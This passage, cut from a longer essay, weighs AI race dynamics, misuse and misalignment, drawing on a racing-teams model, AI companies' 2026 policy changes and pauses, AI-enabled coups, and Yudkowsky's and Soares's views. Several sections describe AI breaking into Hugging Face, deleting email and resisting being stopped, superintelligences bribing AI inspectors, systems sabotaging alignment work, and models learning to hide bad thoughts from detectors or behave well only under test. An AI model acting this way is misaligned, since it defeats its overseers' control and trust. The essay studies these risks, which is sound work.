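| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
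| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. But extra teams can reduce it when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak. A larger µ reduces the danger in every version, because skill counts for more and skimping on safety gains a team less. With five ignorant teams and an enmity of 1, doubling µ lowers the chance of a disaster from 80% to 60%.

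In the model, surprisingly, a disaster is more likely when teams know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to gamble than a team that doesn't know. But ignorance has dangers that the model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might each believe they had a good chance of winning and go to war. States that wanted to slow down together would also need to know what the others were doing.

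### Is a team playing its best response negligent?

Every team in the model knows the risk and accepts it, which fits Krueger's description of a known side effect. To decide whether accepting the risk is negligent, we can ask what would happen if one team behaved better. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this, but the answer follows from their assumptions.

In a race between two teams that don't know their capabilities, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5. If one raises its safety to 1 and the other stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5% and its expected payoff halves, while the chance of a disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. With five teams, a single team that took full precautions would win about one race in 16,000, and the chance of a disaster would remain almost exactly 80%. This illustrates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's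 assumption that the level of risk often doesn't depend on any one party.

A smaller sacrifice is easier to ask for. If one of the two teams raises its safety from 0.50 to 0.55, it loses less than 1% of its expected payoff, and the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to about 47.7%. The loss is so small because each team cuts safety until a further small cut would gain it nothing, and at that point a small increase barely lowers its payoff. A team that refuses to make this increase endangers everyone outside the race for very little gain. Reasonable care includes care for strangers, so by that standard the team is negligent.

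But most of the danger comes from both teams racing, and this negligence explains only a small part of it. If both took full precautions, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5, twice what it gets from racing. Neither can rely on the other to do so, because if one team takes full precautions, the other does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82. The first team then has a reason to cut too, as in the prisoner's dilemma between the freight companies. One can still blame the teams for failing to seek an agreement, but a team that sought one and was refused would be in the same position as before.

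The teams' preferences deserve more of the blame. An enmity of 1 means that a team would rather risk a disaster than see a rival succeed, which is a terrible preference if the disaster could kill everyone. If five ignorant teams considered a disaster at least five times as bad as losing to a rival, they would take full precautions when µ is 1. A defender of reduction can therefore blame the teams' hostility or their indifference to everyone else, but that isn't always fair, because a government may have good reason to fear that its rival would use powerful AI to conquer it. And in the versions where teams know more, a disaster is still about as likely as not when two teams have an enmity of 0.5.

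People also help create the hostility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a belief in the United States that the country is already racing China, and quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, Americans who promote the race are partly responsible for the pressure that American companies later cite as their reason to hurry.

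### A technical failure with a structural cause

The disaster in the race model is a technical failure. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind precautions that ensure an AI system has values compatible with human ones, so we can read the disaster as the result of misalignment. But in the model, the failure happens because teams are racing. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, a team without rivals would choose a safety of 1 and there would be no disaster.

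This supports the opposite reduction, of misalignment to structure, because the developers would have aligned their AI if they hadn't been racing. An engineer who examined the failed system would find the fault inside it, but would have to look at the other teams to learn why nobody had fixed it.

The reverse reduction is incomplete too. Racing teams in the model skip precautions only because precautions slow them down. If engineers halved the speed a team loses to each precaution, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, and the chance of a disaster with five ignorant, hostile teams would fall from 80% to 60%. If they cut the loss to a fifth of its original size, all five teams would take full precautions and the race would be harmless. Either lowering the alignment tax or ending the race can therefore remove the danger without the other.

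The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. If nobody knew how to do that, a team with no competitors and unlimited time might still cause a disaster, and competition would explain a disaster's timing better than its cause.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, a pledge that implied pausing if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy says this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive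 made the same point in an interview cited in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Under the first promise, Anthropic would behave much like the leader in the race model, which can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

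The model gives less support to Anthropic's reason for staying in the race. If one of five ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 drops out and the others adjust, the chance of a disaster falls from 80% to 75%. If one of two drops out, it falls to zero. However, the model treats all teams as alike, while Anthropic's argument depends on it being more careful than its competitors and on its research making their AI safer. Both may be true, but a rival that believed the same about itself would also stay in the race.

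Whether the change was negligent depends partly on what Anthropic could have done alone. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, but that some later safeguards might be impossible without help. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company isn't negligent for failing to provide protection that is impossible, but one can reasonably ask it not to build a model that would need such protection. Anthropic answers that others would build the model anyway.

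Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change alarmed them at first, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on its models' risks, and earlier versions of the policy had already allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they list steps that Anthropic could have promised to take alone with fairly little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. The model supports this point, since it implies that a team can nearly always be slightly more careful without losing much.

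In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Willison lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

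Two companies nevertheless slowed down slightly that summer. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported another pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said it would end that pause only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

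These pauses show that companies can slow down alone for at least a few weeks. Both companies had recently disclosed security incidents, so a pause could also protect them from lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, a benefit the race model leaves out. The pauses somewhat support the charge of negligence, since a company that can pause for several weeks after an incident could probably have done so before it. They are much weaker evidence that a company could stop for a year while its rivals continued.

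One of those incidents fits all three familiar explanations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had not wanted this, which suggests misalignment, but it had also failed to contain the agents, which suggests negligence. If competition had left too little time for better containment, the cause was partly structural, but judging how much competition mattered would require knowing how OpenAI made its decisions.

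### Seizing power and drifting into it

The case for reducing structural risk to misuse is strongest when people deliberately seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on aligned AI that is at least as capable as humans could take control secretly, or manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. They doubt that anyone could be trusted with so much power. They also point out that such a plan requires AI that is at least fairly well aligned with the plotters, because an unreliable system could not carry it out.

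In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a coup could become easier once AI can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. A head of state might openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A company insider might build a secret loyalty into AI that an army then buys, so that it appears to serve the state but really serves the insider. Or a few people at a leading AI project might keep its most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

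All three routes involve misuse, because someone decides to take power. The secret loyalty is also a principal-agent failure, since the army's AI serves somebody else, and from the army's point of view the AI is misaligned too. This overlap is useful in practice because, according to *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, searching for an AI system that hides its own goals poses fairly similar technical problems to searching for one in which somebody has planted a backdoor. In both cases, certain inputs could make the system change its behaviour radically.

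Structure can still influence whether a coup succeeds. A race may leave one project far ahead of the rest, giving the few people who run it an opportunity they would otherwise lack. *Alignment is not all you need* lists this as a separate problem from alignment and warns that whoever gets advanced AI first might gain permanent military, economic or political dominance. Some of those involved may also seize power because they fear a rival will do so first.

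*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes how people could lose power without anyone intending it, if those at the top simply let markets work. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, it compares AI to oil wealth, which leaves a government with less reason to invest in its people. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate more senior jobs.

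It is hard to find negligence in each of these steps. An executive who hires no trainees because AI does the work better is doing what her shareholders expect, and she has no special duty to protect the bargaining power of workers everywhere. Legislators do have a duty to citizens, so one could blame them if they saw the danger and did nothing. But if a country that taxed or slowed automation would fall far behind its rivals, its legislators would be in much the same position as a team in the race model. They could reasonably do something, though perhaps not enough to avert the danger.

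Plots and drift can also combine. Once a state no longer needs its citizens as workers or soldiers, a would-be dictator needs fewer accomplices. A historian might then blame a coup on one person, although years of lawful and mostly well-meant decisions had made it possible. Davidson considers extreme power concentration much more likely than all humans losing power, but that does not establish how much of the concentration would come from plots rather than drift. Inspectors who look for secret loyalties can help against plots, but people would need other sources of influence to counter drift. Drago and Laine therefore want stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes individuals more productive instead of replacing them.

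### Bob's bargain

Sometimes a harmful outcome needs both a person who accepts it and an AI system that pursues it. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a man called Bob who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle otherwise. The system is misaligned because its only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and over time it and others like it will gather resources for that purpose. Bob suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles even when their owners believe climate change will eventually be catastrophic.

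The AI systems eventually devote all the resources in the universe to many thriving 21st-century businesses, and the future is worthless. This sounds like misalignment because the AI systems' values win, but it also sounds like misuse because people like Bob chose the outcome knowingly. Grace adds that it may also have been an accident by the developers or legislators who left the decision to Bob. She thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

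Arguably, fixing either problem would be enough, since an aligned system would eventually hand its gains to Bob and a misaligned one would have little influence if nobody bought it. Both labels are therefore useful for finding remedies, but neither alone explains the outcome, as in the flash war. "Reckless" also fits Bob better than "misuser", because he doesn't want the future to be worthless and just cares about his business more. If he alone refused to buy the software, a competitor using it would probably take his customers and the distant future would hardly change. Preventing this recklessness means changing what nearly every business owner does, which is a job for laws or taxes.

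Better alignment would save the future from Bob, but it could also help someone plan a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that this is a trade-off whose severity depends on the circumstances, though they first present it as a dilemma. They think AI can in principle be aligned without making misuse more likely. For example, developers could train a system to help Bob run his business but refuse to help anyone overthrow a government. That would offer little protection if the developers themselves wanted to overthrow it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider good governance especially important for reducing the danger of misuse.

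## Whether alignment failure would come first

Most of the arguments so far assume that people will one day have powerful AI that does roughly what they ask. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that we will get that far. They can accept that loyal AI systems might race each other into disaster, or that a state with an obedient army might stop serving its citizens. But they expect somebody to build a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, before anybody knows how to align one, and they expect it to kill everyone.

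The objection that alignment failure would come first does not reduce structural risk to misalignment. A doctor may tell a patient that his heart will fail long before his slow-growing tumour matters, without claiming that the tumour is a kind of heart disease. Yudkowsky and Soares can likewise treat structural risk as a separate danger while holding that misaligned AI would kill us before we faced it.

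### Only one try

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people can, would kill everyone. He would settle for an AI system that could carry out one enormously powerful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought current techniques were not on course to achieve even that.

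Yudkowsky's main reason is that people get only one try with the first AI system that could kill them all. Developers can correct weak systems because people survive those systems' mistakes. They must then hope that the same training still works in a much stronger system, which has options the weak ones never had. Some problems may appear only in the stronger system. For example, a system that couldn't get away with deceiving its developers may behave well until it can. Yudkowsky doesn't consider alignment impossible, and wrote that with unlimited retries people would work it out in a hundred years.

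In Yudkowsky's argument, competition matters mainly because it sets a deadline. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too, so a careful leader can't just wait. But he thought that having only one try at alignment would be extremely dangerous even with unlimited time. The claim in the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers even a careful company with no competitors.

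### A bargain that leaves people out

In the freight dilemma, two programs that could read each other's code were able to cooperate. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be good at reasoning about each other's code, and people to be left out because they can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code. He would expect twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

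He thinks this would also defeat plans to make AI systems check each other. Suppose one system designs tiny machines and has the hidden goal of making staples, while another inspects the designs for danger and has the hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that let its designs through, which would give the inspector a good reason to approve them.

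Critch fears nearly the opposite, that companies and their AI systems will fail to reach a bargain. Kosoy's hope that AI systems would design their own cooperation depends on the same bargaining skill that worries Yudkowsky. Better bargaining helps the owners if the systems are loyal to them, but if none of the systems cares about people, it mainly helps the systems divide up what people had. So the reply that capable AI systems would negotiate their way out of a race works only if somebody has already aligned them.

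Yudkowsky's prediction also assumes that each system can verify that the others will keep their promises. That may be possible for a superintelligence, but nobody has shown it for anything as complicated as a large neural network. Less capable systems might be unable to trust each other, in which case people could still use one to check another.

### Soares and the imaginary Critch

Soares's central worry is what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI system's abilities begin to carry over to many new kinds of problems while its alignment does not. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he asks whether other researchers' plans address it. He writes most of his answers as conversations with imaginary versions of those researchers, and warns that he may be misrepresenting them.

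The imaginary Critch wants to persuade the AGI developers not to race or cut corners. Soares replies that "that ship sailed in, like, late 2015". He adds that even if the developers formed an alliance, they would have to end the danger before anyone outside it built an unaligned system, and their leaders would need to tell good plans from bad ones. The imaginary Critch then suggests global regulation. Soares recommends practising on pandemic preparedness first, since the world had just had a warning. He expects that officials won't be able to recognise a real solution and that the cost of building unaligned AGI will fall every year.

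Soares still supports attempts at an alliance and calls good enough global coordination "a win condition", but he doesn't think the world is close to achieving it. He also describes a solution to the sharp left turn as necessary but not sufficient, which is compatible with the real Critch's claim that aligning each AI system would not be enough. Soares doesn't answer that claim because the imaginary Critch never makes it.

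Soares's argument is a bigger problem for *Gradual Disempowerment*. He believes that nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible. If so, nobody could build a superintelligence that faithfully served a government as an institution, which Kulveit's scenario for the state requires. One reader of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) had a similar doubt, expecting alignment to be "hard for any goal". The argument is strong against scenarios with superintelligent civil servants, but weaker against those in which somewhat better versions of today's AI systems replace most workers and soldiers, since their alignment might not need to survive a sharp left turn.

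### What the order changes

Suppose that misaligned AI may kill everyone, and that if it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that people will later lose control for structural reasons. The table gives the total chance of either catastrophe, using invented numbers throughout.

| Problems solved | If a misaligned takeover is 90% likely | If a misaligned takeover is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 60% |
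| Only alignment | 50% | 50% |
| Only the structural problem | 90% | 20% |

In the first column, solving alignment lowers the total by 45 percentage points, while solving the structural problem lowers it by only 5. In the second column, solving the structural problem helps four times as much as solving alignment. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can therefore take structural risk seriously and still think almost everyone should work on something else.

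In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that other failures could come earlier, faster and more dramatically than gradual disempowerment, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails. But he considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem even if humanity survives those failures, and he knows of no good solution.

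The table also treats the two problems as independent, although a race makes misalignment more likely too. If ending the race also lowered the chance of a misaligned takeover from 90% to 60%, solving the structural problem would lower the total risk from 95% to 60%. Even someone very pessimistic about alignment would then have a strong reason to work on the structural problem.

### Continuous progress

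Kulveit told Yudkowsky in 2022 that the sharp boundary he drew between weak and strong AI systems probably doesn't exist. In Yudkowsky's picture, weak systems can't kill everyone but can't help with alignment either, while strong systems could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit expects a range of systems in between. He thinks people can slow down before disaster if they get oversight right and can understand enough of what happens inside a model.

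*Continuity Assumptions* (2022) claims that most reasoning about alignment strategy depends on whether someone expects gradual change or sudden jumps. It argues that if change is gradual, one can easily imagine individual human-level AI systems being almost perfectly aligned while people end up powerless and have no idea what is going on. It also raises the possibility that people align AI with the confused moral values of the early 21st century, and the AI then fills the universe with things of little worth.

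On this view, there may be no date on which developers finish aligning AI. Systems could become better aligned each year while people hand them more decisions, so it would be hard to say which problem came first.

Yudkowsky answers such arguments by saying that people can always find some smooth trend after a surprise, and that there will be one when the world ends too. Smooth progress can also be fast. Suppose that an AI system's ability has to grow 16-fold to go from being useful for alignment research to being able to defeat everyone. If ability doubles every year, people have four years to use such systems, but if it doubles every three months, they have one year. One reader of *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, thought that three years of work with near-human AGI would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely.

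Gradual disempowerment might not take long either. Another reader of Kulveit's 2025 post worried that the word "gradual" suggests decades, when the process could take a few months to a few years. If faster AI progress speeds up both dangers, we can't infer from it which would come first.

Greenblatt's opponent in the 2025 discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied instead that even if perfect alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment, nobody can assume that we will have it. The co-author thought imperfect alignment was more realistic, with obvious chances to gain performance by giving up safety. The co-author added that even if alignment were easy, developers who didn't bother to check it would still have an advantage, because checking takes resources.

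Misalignment and competition would then occur together, because a company would release a flawed system to avoid falling behind. Yudkowsky could accept this and still deny that waiting would have saved anyone. The disagreement is about how much safer a developer could make its AI with more time and care. If a careful developer could make its AI safe, as the model of racing teams assumed, competition is the main obstacle. If no practical amount of testing could show that the first superintelligence was safe, ending the race would save us only if people used the extra time to discover a better method.

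### Can AI stay partly aligned?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives another reason to doubt that structural problems would have time to develop. He finds gradual disempowerment most distinctive when AI remains somewhat, but not badly, misaligned. If AI were badly misaligned, the concern would again be AI that seeks power, and if it were very well aligned, he thinks people would keep control. But he doubts that AI would stay in between for long.

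He expects millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If they are aligned well enough to make some progress, they will produce better-aligned successors, which will make more progress. If they are badly misaligned, they may sabotage the work while pretending to help.

The first half of this argument requires AI systems to fix flaws faster than new ones appear. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws, and alignment work removes half of them before the next generation. After four generations, fewer than one flaw would remain on average. But new abilities may bring new flaws, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If each generation adds five, they replace the five that were removed, and the total stays at ten. The number would start to halve again if developers stopped making their systems more capable, but competition gives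 them a reason to continue, so in this example it keeps AI from becoming fully aligned.

People would also have to recognise good alignment work. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he was more optimistic partly because AI systems would eventually do most of the work. Yudkowsky's reply, in his 2022 list, is that people can't reliably judge the plans of a system much smarter than they are. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes a related argument by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that early AGI is more likely to produce "slop" than to plot against us. It would fail to solve the alignment problems of stronger AI, but people would find the work too hard to check and convince themselves that it had succeeded.

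This weakens Davidson's argument but doesn't refute it. Some work, such as a mathematical proof whose steps a computer can verify, is much easier to check than to produce. It is unclear how much alignment research is like that.

Davidson also considers AI that neither helps nor sabotages. Such a system wants the reward for its current task but has no ambitions in the wider world. It isn't motivated to solve alignment, but it doesn't try to stop people from improving their oversight, and once it has its reward it doesn't keep hiding what it did. Davidson thinks people would probably notice the problem. Their attempts to fix it might produce AI that is truly aligned, or AI that seeks power on a global scale.

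Yudkowsky's list suggests that a fix could go wrong if developers train a system whenever a detector finds a bad thought, because this encourages both better thoughts and bad thoughts that the detector misses. A system that once did poor alignment work openly might learn to hide it.

Alternatively, people might notice the problem and not fix it. A company whose customers are happy with a flattering AI system has little reason to make it more truthful. Davidson allows for this when he says people might solve technical alignment but choose not to align AI with human interests. His argument is a good reason to doubt that partial alignment would last for many decades, but it is less reassuring about the next few years, when governments could replace soldiers and officials with AI and find it hard to bring them back.

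### What current systems show

Today's AI systems seem partly aligned. They usually do what people ask, but sometimes they go well beyond it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* lists some smaller failures. The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an AI agent to her email, and it began deleting messages. Her attempts to stop it failed until she ran to her computer. Another agent at Meta posted an answer without approval. An employee followed its inaccurate advice, which temporarily gave staff access to sensitive data they had no permission to see.

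None of these failures shows that an AI system was trying to take over. An agent that deletes email may have misunderstood its instructions, which would not be misalignment in Christiano's sense. Or it may have been pursuing something its user didn't want, and an outsider often can't tell which.

Pessimists don't expect weak systems to settle the question anyway. Soares wrote that his view doesn't predict much more advance evidence than people already had in 2022, and that it would be a mistake to feel reassured because language models can answer ethical questions. By that reasoning, bad behaviour by today's systems is also fairly weak evidence for the pessimists. For example, if such incidents had a 90% chance of appearing by 2026 on Yudkowsky's view and an 80% chance on Kulveit's, someone who started out undecided between them should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of only about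 53%.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026 after disclosing security incidents, which gives Kulveit's side some support. But those incidents were visible, and Yudkowsky is most afraid of a system that passes its tests because it has learned what its developers want to see. It would be more informative to know whether visible failures become rarer as models become more capable, provided testers can rule out models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

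### Failing at the easier problems

The technical pessimists also have little faith in institutions. Soares wrote that he considers alignment a problem of normal difficulty that very few people are trying to solve, and predicted "death by problem not assailed". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth summarises Yudkowsky as expecting us to die of easier problems before we reach the deepest technical one. On this account, that problem would kill even a species far more competent than ours.

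*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* puts more weight on the easier problems. In one scenario, AI systems only slightly more capable than people slowly develop a deadly virus with the help of human sympathisers. They document some of the work on public blogs, but the people who care have no power to stop it. In other scenarios, a ministry orders a company to turn off its safety filters because they are hurting industry, or companies refuse to use alignment techniques that would raise their costs by 2%.

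The essay compares this to Critch's production web, but its AI systems have goals that anyone could recognise as bad. These stories therefore involve both misalignment and negligence, and they do little to show that loyal AI would be dangerous. They are better evidence about which obstacle comes first. A perfect alignment method would not save people who refused to give up 2% for it.

One reader replied that without superintelligence, a disaster is much less likely to kill everyone. It might leave survivors but destroy the factories that make AI chips, which would slow AI development. Another reader hoped for a damaging near miss that would make organisations more careful. The essay expresses the same hope but still predicts that superintelligence will kill us if we survive long enough to build it.

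Yudkowsky and Soares's institute wants a halt to AI development. A halt would put companies and states in the same dilemma as the freight boards, since each could gain by continuing. So even if misaligned superintelligence is what would kill us, people may have to solve a collective action problem first to get enough time to prevent it.
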